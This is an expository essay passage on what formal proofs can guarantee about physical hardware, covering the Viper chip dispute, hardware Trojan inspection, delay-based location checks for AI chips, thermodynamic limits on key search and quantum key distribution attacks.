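> probability that the chip meets its specification ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + …)

If there is one chance in a billion that the proof is wrong and one in a hundred that the chip differs from its description, the guarantee that the chip meets its specification is at most 99%. Making the proof checker a thousand times more reliable would barely improve this. The actual probability may be higher than the guarantee, since a chip can meet its specification even when an assumption is false.

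Fetzer's own position was fairly mild. In a newsgroup post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he held that formal proofs provide inconclusive evidence about a program's performance and should be used alongside other methods. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him, replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". Another participant, Ralph Johnson, objected to the word "inconclusive". He argued that testing gives no absolute guarantee either, and that a proof does let one conclude that certain coding errors are absent.

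### What people proved about Viper

The Viper microprocessor became the test case for this argument. Its promotional material promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Viper's designers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) had described it at four levels, from top to bottom: whole instructions, the events within them (the major state level), units such as the instruction decoder and the memory (the block level), and the gates.

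| Levels compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major state | Proof in HOL | Complete, but did not cover arithmetic |
| Top and block | Proof in HOL | Unfinished |
| Block and gates | Simulation and automatic analysis | No formal proof in a proof assistant |
| Gates and finished chip | Tests | No known failure of a chip as of 1990 |

Cohn deduced what the block-level model does with each instruction, but for practical reasons did not finish comparing the results with the top level. Clive Pygott at RSRE checked the gates by "intelligent exhaustion", which simulates a circuit with carefully chosen inputs. Because this method relied too much on human care, RSRE later replaced it with an automatic analyser called NODEN. NODEN confirmed most of a newer version, Viper 1A, but could not check the circuits that compare the outputs of two paired chips, because those circuits had too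 many inputs.

NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company that verified hardware and software. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found too little evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct. They also found gaps in the specification. Viper was supposed to stop if its memory took too long to respond, an important safety feature, but the top-level specification did not represent time and so could not express this requirement.

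Even the treatment of addition was incomplete. A 32-bit pattern can represent either a positive whole number or a signed number, which may be negative. The specification gave a rule for combining the bits of two patterns, but nobody had shown that the rule adds signed numbers correctly, or that the chip's overflow signal appears exactly when the true sum is too large to represent. Brock and Hunt argued that a programmer therefore could not use the rule to prove that a program adds two signed numbers, though they did not say the rule was wrong.

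### Errors in the models but not in the chips

Cohn reports that work on the proof revealed minor errors in both the top-level specification and the major state model. The designers had not intended any of them, and none appeared in the manufactured chips.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because it happened as a result of the weak links between the models and the chips. The manufacturer was already making chips when the Cambridge work on the major state model began, and the chips were finished and on sale by the time work started on the block model. The manufacturers had apparently used different design documents from the verifiers. An error could therefore appear in the models but not in the chips or, far more dangerously, in the chips but not in the models.

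Cohn made one of the mistakes. RSRE had supplied the block model partly as a diagram, and translating it into logic took some guesswork, for example where wires in different places had the same name. Cohn's first attempt swapped the names of two wires. Cohn deduced plausible results from this model and noticed the error only later, by chance. HOL could not have detected it, because the deductions were valid.

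Cohn concluded that nobody can verify either a chip or an intention. An intention is in the minds of the designers, who can write it down but cannot prove that they have done so accurately. A chip is a material object that people can observe and measure. Verifiers therefore compare a model of what the designers wanted with a model of what the factory made, and either model may be inaccurate. Cohn thought that clearer specifications, more realistic models and a common language for designers, verifiers and manufacturers would help.

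In the 1980s, Cohn guessed that abstract proofs of this kind contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems. A nuclear plant, for example, also depends on its operators, its mechanical parts and how well people communicate. The guess was about the least reliable parts of systems at that time, and Cohn meant it as a reason for more research.

In the foreword to the NASA report, John Kershaw, who led the Viper project, accepted Fetzer's point that one cannot strictly claim a proof of any physical device. His team had put almost as much effort into protecting against breakdowns as into making the design correct. They were also paying for a second gate-level design in a different technology, to guard against faults in the design software and the factory.

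### The dispute over the word "proof"

Teknis, an Australian company, was using Viper in a 12-million-Australian-dollar system to control railway signals and crossings. A July 1990 article in *Computer Weekly*, which Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, reported that Teknis was threatening legal action for misrepresentation against the Ministry of Defence and Charter Technologies, which held the licence to sell the technology. Charter said that nobody had shown it Cohn's critical report of May 1988 until mid-1989.

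The ministry called the matter one of "interpretation of the words" and said it knew of no Viper chip that had failed. This was a weak defence, because an absence of known failures does not give customers the proof they paid for, and the chip had hardly any users outside the military at that point.

Charter then sued the ministry, but went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge decided what a proof of a chip would be. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, wrote that the controversy revealed "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'". The advertisements were roughly true in the sense used by engineers who counted thorough simulation and careful informal argument as proof, but the claim about the gates was false in the logicians' sense of a sequence of valid steps from stated axioms.

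### A chip made from its verified design

Computational Logic showed that the links could be much stronger. The specification of its FM8502 processor allowed for slow memory, and the proof that the design met this specification held however long the memory took to respond. Another proof covered resetting the machine, which Viper's top-level specification had left out.

The company's next processor, the FM9001, was manufactured in the early 1990s. Its engineers wrote the gate-level design in a language with a formally defined meaning and used a theorem prover to show that the design carries out the processor's instructions as specified. A program then translated the design into the format used by the manufacturer, LSI Logic. LSI Logic therefore made the chips from the same design that the engineers had proved correct, as Cohn had recommended.

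Engineers then tested the finished chips against the specification and found no errors in the design. These tests were still necessary because the theorem was proved on the assumption that the gates behave as the manufacturer's library describes. The translation program could also have had a bug, the factory could have made a bad chip, and a signal could have arrived too late.

*Computational Intention* points out that running a program also tests everything beneath it, including the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. A successful test therefore supports all the assumptions together, including unstated ones, but when a test fails, it doesn't show which assumption was false. Success on a few thousand test programs is also only weak evidence against faults that appear only for rare inputs.

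The FM9001's proof was valuable against design errors, which no inspection of a chip can catch. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The affected chips matched their design, but the design was wrong. Intel set aside 475 million dollars to deal with the consequences.

Verified software has a similar record. Paulson asked how the developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test it. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof doesn't cover, and timing. They also check that the specification matches what they meant. The evidence he cites suggests that people rarely, if ever, find bugs in the verified parts. He thinks testing alone would be much worse, because a computer can work well and still fail catastrophically under one arbitrary condition.

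### Symbols, initial conditions and world models

The same dispute arose again when Tegmark and Omohundro proposed provably compliant hardware. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world, which is Fetzer's second premise. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check its landing software, but not the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk to a Mars mission, and about half of all such missions have failed. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

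Dickson also argued that nobody can measure initial conditions well enough. Predicting what a physical system will do requires knowing its present state as well as the laws of physics. Google's researchers had recently mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the work took years and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. A safety proof would be hopeless if it needed that sort of information about the people a new virus might infect.

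This objection is strong against proofs about bodies but much weaker against proofs about chips, because engineers design digital circuits so that most details of their initial state don't matter. Each gate takes a degraded 0 or 1 and outputs a clean one, so the proof needs only a range for each voltage. A reset signal also puts the important registers into a known state, and a proof about the reset circuit can show that this happens whatever they held before. The proof still needs measurements of the initial conditions that a reset cannot change, such as where the transistors are and whether they work.

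One commenter complained that Dickson had replaced the proposal with a more extravagant one. Dickson had discussed simulating all 36 trillion cells of a human body for years to find out whether a piece of DNA is harmful, but the proposal was for narrower checks on what a machine makes. The complaint is fair for the version in which the machine follows a list of permitted sequences, but less so for the broader claims about preventing harm, which Dickson was entitled to take at face value.

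McCarthy had distinguished two kinds of specification in 1989, using the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. The first defines when the program must tell a pilot that the runway is clear. It concerns inputs and outputs, so a proof that the program meets it needs only the program's text and the rules of its language. The second requires that the aircraft land safely, and proving that also takes a theory of pilots, radios and aircraft. McCarthy wanted people to write both specifications and to prove, within such a theory, that the first implies the second. For the DNA machine, "make only listed sequences" is closer to the first kind, and "nobody falls ill" is the second.

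Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, objects to the theories themselves. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof based on a world model has not solved the problem but only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen.

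Moving a problem can still be useful if the new problem is easier. Nobody can test directly that a chip will never pass a forbidden sequence, because there are far too many possible inputs. A proof can replace that claim with ones engineers can test, such as that each kind of gate switches within 34 picoseconds and that the wires run where the drawing shows them. The row-hammer attacks show how this can go wrong, because the proof there depended on an assumption about memory that nobody had noticed. Threat modelling is a good way to find such assumptions, so it seems better to use it alongside proof.

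Dickson's most relevant question for hardware is how anybody can know that even a perfect proof about a machine describes the machine in front of them. The actual circuit board may have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, so he thought a proof would have to come with intensive physical inspection.

### Comparing finished chips with their layouts

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tried that kind of inspection in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They tested whether people can find hardware Trojans by comparing a chip with its layout, the file that specifies which shapes the factory should make on each layer. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip, for example one that leaks a secret or lets somebody switch the chip off remotely.

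They used four chips of different generations, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed the chips, so he had both the layouts and the finished chips. A "red team" could not easily alter the existing chips, so it made small changes to the layout files instead, which creates the same sort of mismatch. A "blue team" then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

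The blue team removed material from each chip and took thousands of pictures of its lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Those layers contain the standard cells, the ready-made gates and flip-flops that designers use to build a circuit. Software lined up the pictures with the layout and compared them cell by cell.

According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The results by generation were:

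| Nominal feature size | Changes missed |
|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | None |
| 65 nanometres | None |
| 40 nanometres | None |
| 28 nanometres | Three |

The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The team expects a clean room and a better microscope to help.

These are good results for equipment that was not specially designed for the job. But even detecting all 40 changes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method misses fewer than about 7.5% of similar changes, and a real attacker would look for different ones. The false alarm rate, about one in 3,000 cells, is also a problem for large chips. A processor with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

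A small, old-fashioned chip is much easier to inspect. Inspecting 300,000 cells would produce about 100 false alarms, which a few people could check by hand. Large features also make it easier to derive a transistor's behaviour and to protect memory from disturbance, so easier inspection is a third reason to use them in the chip that guards a DNA synthesis machine.

Comparing microscope images of a chip with its layout complements a proof because the two cover different errors. Puschner and colleagues assume that the layout is free of back doors. A proof can show that the gate-level design meets its specification, and chip designers already use software that extracts the circuit from a layout and checks that it matches the gates. The image comparison then checks the silicon against the layout.

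### What the images leave unseen

Pictures of the lowest layers do not show changes confined to the wiring above them, and they may not show which atoms the factory has added to the silicon. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed a Trojan that alters only these atoms, so that some transistors are permanently on or off while every visible shape still matches the layout. They applied it to a random-number generator based on Intel's published design. The altered generator could produce keys with as little as 32 bits of real unpredictability, or about four billion possibilities, and its output still passed the standard tests. A year later another group showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes if the chip is prepared so that differently treated silicon looks brighter or darker.

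Other properties don't show up in photographs. Trapped charge can shift a transistor's threshold voltage, and a wire can look normal but have too much resistance. Engineers have to check these properties electrically, by measuring test transistors on each wafer and by running each finished chip at the highest and lowest permitted supply voltages to see whether it works.

Electrical tests are much better at finding accidental defects than deliberate ones. An attacker can add a circuit that does nothing until a particular 64-bit number appears at the input. If testers tried a billion random numbers every second for a year, they would cover about 3 × 10¹⁶ of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, giving them less than a 0.2% chance of triggering the circuit. A microscope might reveal it immediately.

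The microscope method destroys the chip. X-rays can image the inside of a chip without removing its layers one at a time, but the sharpest images so far come from tiny samples that researchers cut out of it. The most thoroughly examined chips are therefore no longer usable.

If an attacker alters the masks, the stencils the factory uses to print every chip, all the chips have the same change and examining a few may be enough. If the attacker alters or swaps individual chips, the buyer has to rely on sampling. Suppose ten chips in a batch of 1,000 are bad and inspection always recognises a bad chip. Examining 100 chips at random would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and examining 300 would miss them about 3% of the time.

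Sampling doesn't help against an attacker who alters a single chip and knows where it will go. The buyer can counter this by choosing at random which chip to install. If one chip in 1,000 is bad and the attacker cannot influence the choice, the chance that the bad chip ends up in the DNA synthesis machine is one in 1,000. The buyer would treat that figure as the doubt about whether this chip matches its description, and add it to the doubts about the other assumptions. The buyer has to make the random choice just before sealing the machine, because an attacker who can reach the chip afterwards can replace it.

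## Physical limits that bind every device

Deriving a chip's behaviour requires knowing what is inside the chip, which is laborious to inspect. A guarantee based on a physical limit that applies to every device, such as the speed of light, needs no transistor model, and it holds even for an attacker's machines, which the defender may never see.

### How a prompt reply limits distance

Suppose a server sends a chip a random number, called a challenge, and the chip returns an answer that depends on it. If the chip is a distance *d* away and *c* is the speed of light, the challenge takes at least *d*/*c* to arrive and the answer takes at least *d*/*c* to come back. The total time *t* is therefore at least 2*d*/*c*, so

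> *d* ≤ *ct*/2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This is true for optical fibre, radio and any technology that somebody invents later. But the theorem has three other hypotheses:

- **The clock is accurate.** If the server's clock misses one millisecond, the bound is wrong by 150 kilometres. The server also has to be where its operator thinks it is. The chip's clock doesn't matter, unless the scheme relies on a time that the chip writes on its message, which could be false.
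- **The challenge is unpredictable.** If someone could predict it, a distant chip could send the answer early enough to arrive on time.
- **The secret key is still inside this chip.** Computing the answer requires a key that should exist nowhere else. If somebody has copied the key, the reply shows only that some device holding the key is nearby.

The last hypothesis again concerns the chip's interior. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that adversaries with physical access might extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their method identified up to 100% of GPUs correctly in small tests. A fingerprint may well be harder to copy than a key, but the evidence for this comes from experiments on GPUs, not from the speed of light.

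In 2009 Nishanth Chandran and colleagues proved that if a device has no secret, several accomplices placed around its supposed position can always imitate it by working together.

### Why delay only loosens the bound

Internet traffic takes detours, waits in queues and passes through glass, where light moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If these delays add a time *w* to the round trip, the total time is *t* = 2*d*/*c* + *w*, where *d* is the true distance to the chip and *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum. The upper bound on the distance, *ct*/2, then exceeds *d* by *cw*/2. Since *w* is never negative, the chip is never farther away than the bound, though a long delay can make the bound too loose to show that a nearby chip is near.

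With several servers, the chip must lie inside a circle around each one. An attacker who delays the replies enlarges the circles, but the chip's true position stays inside all of them. The check can prove that a chip is within some distance of a server, but it can't prove that the chip is beyond that distance.

On real networks, the bound can be too loose to help. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai. That is slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A reply after 356 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 53,000 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply that takes longer than about 134 milliseconds does not rule out any location.

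Ruling out nearby locations also requires fast replies. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk can rule out that a chip is in Kaliningrad only if the chip's reply arrives within 0.67 milliseconds. A chip that spends a millisecond computing its answer would always fail this test.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way round this in 1993. The chip commits to a list of secret random bits. The server then sends random bits one at a time, and the chip immediately combines each with the next secret bit, using a single logic gate, and returns the result. The chip reveals its list and signs a record of the exchange only after the last round, with no time limit. An impostor who replies sooner than the real chip could must guess, and has a one in two chance of being right in each round. The chance of guessing every bit correctly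 over 64 rounds is about 5 in 10²⁰.

### Bounds and estimates

The simplest formula in the IAPS paper uses the speed of light in fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second. This reduces the limit for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,500 kilometres to 1,000. But that speed is a property of glass. Radio waves in air travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so an attacker with a good radio link could be almost 1,500 kilometres away and still pass.

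IAPS points out that using the speed of light in a vacuum makes the limit physically impossible to beat, but compliant chips with ordinary connections would often reply too late, perhaps in more than half of cases. A regulator who wants a result that follows from physical law therefore has to accept many inconclusive checks or place servers very close to the chips.

Other schemes use typical network delays to estimate the most likely location. These are more precise, but an attacker can mislead them by making replies slower or faster than expected. According to IAPS, researchers in 2010 moved the apparent location of a machine by up to 1,000 kilometres by adding delay, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An attacker can speed up replies by leasing a private fibre line, which IAPS thinks would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. An attacker can also take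 over the servers. In one study, controlling a third of them shifted the estimate by about 700 kilometres.

### Location checks for AI chips

Interest in these checks comes mostly from US export controls. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

IAPS expects delay-based methods to locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and the placement of servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the distances from several servers to estimate a chip's location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the approach "relatively low precision". The best recent algorithms have a median error below 10 kilometres when servers surround the target, but half of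 the errors are larger, so this figure is not a bound.

Engineers have already tried the idea on real chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 and estimate that a worldwide network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The checks work only when a chip is running and online, so they reveal little about chips in warehouses or in transit.

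TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, describes Nvidia software that estimates which country a chip is in from its communication times with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. By then, the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It supports three generations of GPU, but Nvidia offers cryptographic checks that a GPU is authentic only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

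The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some way of verifying where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that inspections, company attestations and delay measurements could all qualify. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

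*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours delay measurements backed by physical inspections, but warns that they have significant shortcomings. It recommends that an independent body run the servers, which makes the hypothesis about the clock easier to believe. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them.

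Inspectors can also be fooled by tricks that would not defeat a cryptographic check. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers. A replica has no cryptographic key, so it could not answer a challenge.

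### The energy needed to try every key

The location check assumes that nobody can work out the chip's secret key. An attacker could in principle try every possible key, but thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy an ordinary computer would need to do this.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasure takes a memory that might hold 0 or 1 and leaves it in a single state. But the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state, so the lost distinction has to survive in the surroundings, as random motion. The average heat released is at least

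> *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a microscopic glass bead and erased it. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat came to Landauer's bound.

Suppose that a computer overwrites at least one bit each time it moves to the next key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so counting through them all releases at least

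> 2¹²⁸ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10¹⁸ joules

The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so this amount would last about 14 hours. The Sun emits the same amount in under three billionths of a second. Landauer's bound therefore does not rule out searching for a 128-bit key.

In today's computers, charging and discharging the 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ farad load from earlier at 1 volt takes about 400,000 times Landauer's minimum energy. If testing a key takes 10,000 such operations, the full search needs about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, or nearly seven million years of world energy use. The inefficiency of current hardware therefore protects 128-bit keys from this kind of search, and that protection could weaken as hardware improves.

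For a 256-bit key, the minimum energy is about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which the Sun would take about 3 × 10²² years to emit. Moving the computer to deep space, where the temperature is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, lowers the minimum only about a hundredfold.

Even here, physics makes a successful attack improbable but not impossible, because an attacker might guess the key early. With all the energy the Sun emits in a year, a computer running at Landauer's limit could try about 4 × 10⁵⁴ keys. Its chance of finding a randomly chosen 256-bit key would be about 4 in 10²³.

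### Attacks that escape the energy bound

The calculation assumes that the attacker has to try the keys one by one and that each trial erases a bit, but neither assumption is a law of physics.

Reversible computing avoids the erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in steps that can be undone. The computer keeps all its intermediate results while it tests a key. If the key doesn't fit, it runs the steps backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. It then adds one to the key, which is also reversible because subtracting one restores the old value. Landauer's bound does not forbid such a machine, but nobody has built one near the necessary scale.

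Energy also limits how fast a device can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy *E* above its minimum needs at least *h*/(4*E*) to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all its mass-energy for computing, it could make about 5 × 10⁵⁰ such changes a second. At one change per key, it would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try every 256-bit key. A computer with the mass of the Earth would need 36 seconds, and although such a machine is absurd, this limit alone does not rule it out.

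Quantum search avoids trying every key. In 1996 Lov Grover described a quantum algorithm that finds one item among *N* in about 0.8 × √*N* steps. For a 128-bit key that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, and for a 256-bit key about 2.7 × 10³⁸, close to the number of 128-bit keys. The steps are reversible, so Landauer's bound doesn't apply to them directly, but correcting errors in a real quantum computer does erase bits.

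A flaw in the cipher can make the number of keys almost irrelevant. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve these ciphers by hand, because the most common symbol in an English message probably stands for E. Modern ciphers have survived decades of attempts to find shortcuts. That is good evidence against such flaws, but it comes from mathematics and experience, not from thermodynamics.

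The hardware may also make the attacker's search easier. The altered random-number generator from the previous section could produce only 2³² different keys, and Landauer's minimum energy for searching them is about 10⁻¹¹ joules.

### Where, how fast and how much

Laws that hold for every device can support some specifications when combined with a measurement. The time a device takes to reply limits how far away it can be. The distance between two data centres limits how fast they can work together. If they are 3,000 kilometres apart and each step has to wait for a reply to the last, they can complete at most 50 steps a second. The measured power use of an ordinary, irreversible machine limits how much computing it can do. These laws do not rule out GPUs that run unchecked programs.

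The last of these limits, Landauer's bound, is very loose. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the bound would allow about 240,000 times as many operations for the same power. A regulator estimating computing from electricity bills would get a much better estimate from the measured efficiency of real chips, but would then have to assume that nobody has a more efficient chip.

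No comparable measurement shows which program is running. The nearest attempt is software attestation, in which a verifier asks a device to compute a checksum of its memory, in an unpredictable order and by a strict deadline. Malicious code would have to do extra work to hide itself, so it would answer late. But the deadline depends on the speed of the device's processor, and the check fails if the device can get the answer from a faster machine. The check therefore relies on a description of the device, as a derivation does.

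In a security argument, defenders can derive their own chip's behaviour from a description of it, because they can design and inspect the chip. They have no such description of the attacker's computers, so a limit that applies to every possible machine is much more useful there.

Suppose the chip that guards a DNA synthesis machine accepts changes to its list of permitted sequences only if they carry a code made with a 256-bit secret key. Landauer's bound helps show that no ordinary computer, however large, could find the key by trying every possibility. Whether the chip checks the code before changing the list still depends on its transistors.

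## Quantum key distribution, where physics is a premise of the security proof

To protect the DNA synthesis machine, the secret key must reach the biosafety board and the chip but nobody else. Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people produce a shared key by sending light through an optical fibre, even if a spy controls the fibre. The usual ways to agree on a key over an open line rely on mathematical problems that seem hard to solve, such as factoring large numbers. Promoters of QKD have said since the 1990s that the laws of physics guarantee its security, and no other field has made this kind of claim for so long.

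### How measuring a photon gives a spy away

Cryptographers call the two people Alice and Bob and the spy Eve. In the best-known protocol, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, Alice sends Bob single photons and stores a random bit in the polarisation of each. For each photon, she picks one of two codes at random. In the upright code, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In the diagonal code, the two diagonal directions mean 0 and 1. Bob measures each photon using a code he also picks at random. If he picks Alice's code, he gets her bit. Otherwise, his result is random. Later they announce their codes, but not their bits, and keep only the bits for which the codes agree.

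Eve does not know the code when the photon passes her, and quantum mechanics does not allow her to copy a photon in an unknown state. If she measures it with the wrong code, she changes its polarisation, and Bob's result becomes random. She picks the wrong code half the time, and Bob then gets the wrong bit half the time, so measuring every photon causes errors in a quarter of the bits they keep. If Alice and Bob compare 100 of these bits, the chance that they find no error is

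> (3/4)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³

Eve could measure only a few photons and hide among the errors that any real fibre produces. Alice and Bob therefore blame her for all the errors. If a fraction *Q* of the bits disagree, then for a long key Eve's uncertainty about each of Alice's bits is at least

> 1 − *h*(*Q*), where *h*(*Q*) = −*Q* log₂ *Q* − (1 − *Q*) log₂(1 − *Q*)

If *Q* is 5%, *h*(*Q*) is about 0.29, so Eve lacks at least 0.71 bits of information per bit. Correcting the errors over a public line reveals another 0.29, which leaves about 0.43. Alice and Bob then shorten their string to about 43% of its original length. For example, if Eve knows only one of two bits, she cannot tell whether they are equal, so the answer can serve as one secret bit. When *Q* exceeds about 11%, no secrecy is left and they abandon the attempt.

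Eve can always prevent Alice and Bob from getting a key by cutting the fibre, which forces them to abandon the protocol. The theorem guarantees only that she will not learn the key.

### What the theorem promises

No real protocol produces a perfectly secret key, so the definition of security includes a failure probability *ε*. *Security in quantum cryptography* (Portmann and Renner, 2021) explains *ε* by comparing the real system with an ideal one, which gives Alice and Bob a perfectly random key and tells Eve nothing about it. A judge interacts with one of the two systems, sees the key and Eve's data, and guesses which system it is. If the best possible judge is right with probability *p*, then *ε* = 2*p* − 1. If even that judge can only guess at random, *p* is 1/2 and *ε* is 0. The judge may have unlimited computing power, so faster computers and better algorithms cannot weaken the guarantee.

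One can read *ε* as the probability that something goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how bad the failure would be. The failure probabilities of separate runs add up. If Alice and Bob make a key every second for a century with an *ε* of 10⁻¹⁸, the total probability of failure is about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

The field took about twenty years to settle on this definition. Early proofs were valid, but their specification was too weak. It only bounded the information about the key that Eve could get by measuring whatever she had intercepted. In 2007 Robert König and colleagues showed that a key could meet that specification and still be unsafe, because once Eve learned the first part of the key she could work out the rest. She might learn the first part by guessing how a message begins.

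Portmann and Renner list three standard assumptions:

1. Quantum theory describes all the devices and communication lines correctly and completely.
2. Nobody can alter the ordinary messages that Alice and Bob exchange, or insert new ones.
3. The devices that Alice and Bob use do exactly what they are instructed to do.

The security proof assumes that quantum theory describes photons correctly and completely, which is much like assuming that the Core Theory holds in a chip. "Completely" means that photons have no hidden properties that Eve, the eavesdropper, could read. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued in 2011 that quantum theory is complete if it is correct and people can choose their measurements freely.

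Alice and Bob need a short secret key at the start to protect their ordinary messages. QKD therefore lengthens a key they already share, and the biosafety board would still have to deliver the first key by other means.

The assumption that the devices obey their instructions covers almost everything that makes a proof about a chip difficult. For instance, a laser that should emit one photon sometimes emits two with the same polarisation, and Eve can keep one and let the other pass undisturbed. Researchers had to know about the extra photon before they could change the protocol and the proof to deal with it.

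### The detectors that obeyed an attacker

*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues, 2010) showed how badly the assumption about devices can fail. The team tested two commercial systems, one from ID Quantique and one from MagiQ Technologies. The security proofs rested on the assumption that Bob's detectors respond to single photons. Bright light sent down the fibre turned the detectors into ordinary light meters that no longer did so, and an attacker could then control what they registered.

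The researchers concluded that Eve could get a perfect copy of the raw key without causing the errors that should reveal her. They controlled the detectors in their laboratory but did not build a complete eavesdropping device for the commercial systems. Others had already built one for an experimental link 290 metres long. ID Quantique added countermeasures before the results came out, and MagiQ said it had discontinued its model.

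The theorem was still correct, and quantum mechanics describes a detector in bright light well, but the detectors didn't behave as the proofs assumed. Row-hammer broke proofs about memory in the same way. Lydersen and colleagues wanted engineers to remove the large loopholes and theorists to include the remaining imperfections in the proofs, rather than give up on provable security. They also pointed out that a light meter added to catch such attacks would itself have to be part of the proof.

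*The black paper of quantum cryptography* (Scarani and Kurtsiefer 2012, dating from 2009) had already warned that the field's slogan, "security based on the laws of physics", is defensible but was heard as security based *only* on the laws of physics. The paper compares QKD with a courier who carries a key on a disc. Alice has to trust that her computer and Bob's do not leak, that the courier is honest when setting out, and that nobody corrupts the courier on the way. In QKD, the laws of physics replace only the last of these assumptions, and Alice and Bob still have to check the other two.

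Scarani and Kurtsiefer list about ten ways equipment had leaked information or could leak it. In Bennett and Brassard's first demonstration, for example, the power supplies made a noise that depended on the setting, so Eve could have listened. Scarani and Kurtsiefer deny that these flaws were careless mistakes. Competent people had designed the devices, referees had accepted the security claims, and each flaw took a real discovery to find. Once found, each could be fixed or at least bounded, but nobody could show that the list was complete. In their view, invoking the laws of physics at this point gives those laws "a responsibility they cannot possibly bear".

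### Bernstein's argument that the laws themselves leak

All of those flaws might have been avoidable, but *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?* (Bernstein 2018) argues that some leakage may not be. Bernstein asks for a theorem of the same form as one about a chip, which would assume the laws of physics and certain physical actions by Alice and Bob, and conclude that the key is secret. He could not find Maxwell's equations in the assumptions or the reasoning of the published proofs, even though the equipment handles its secrets as electrical signals. The proofs instead assume that Eve cannot observe what happens inside the two laboratories.

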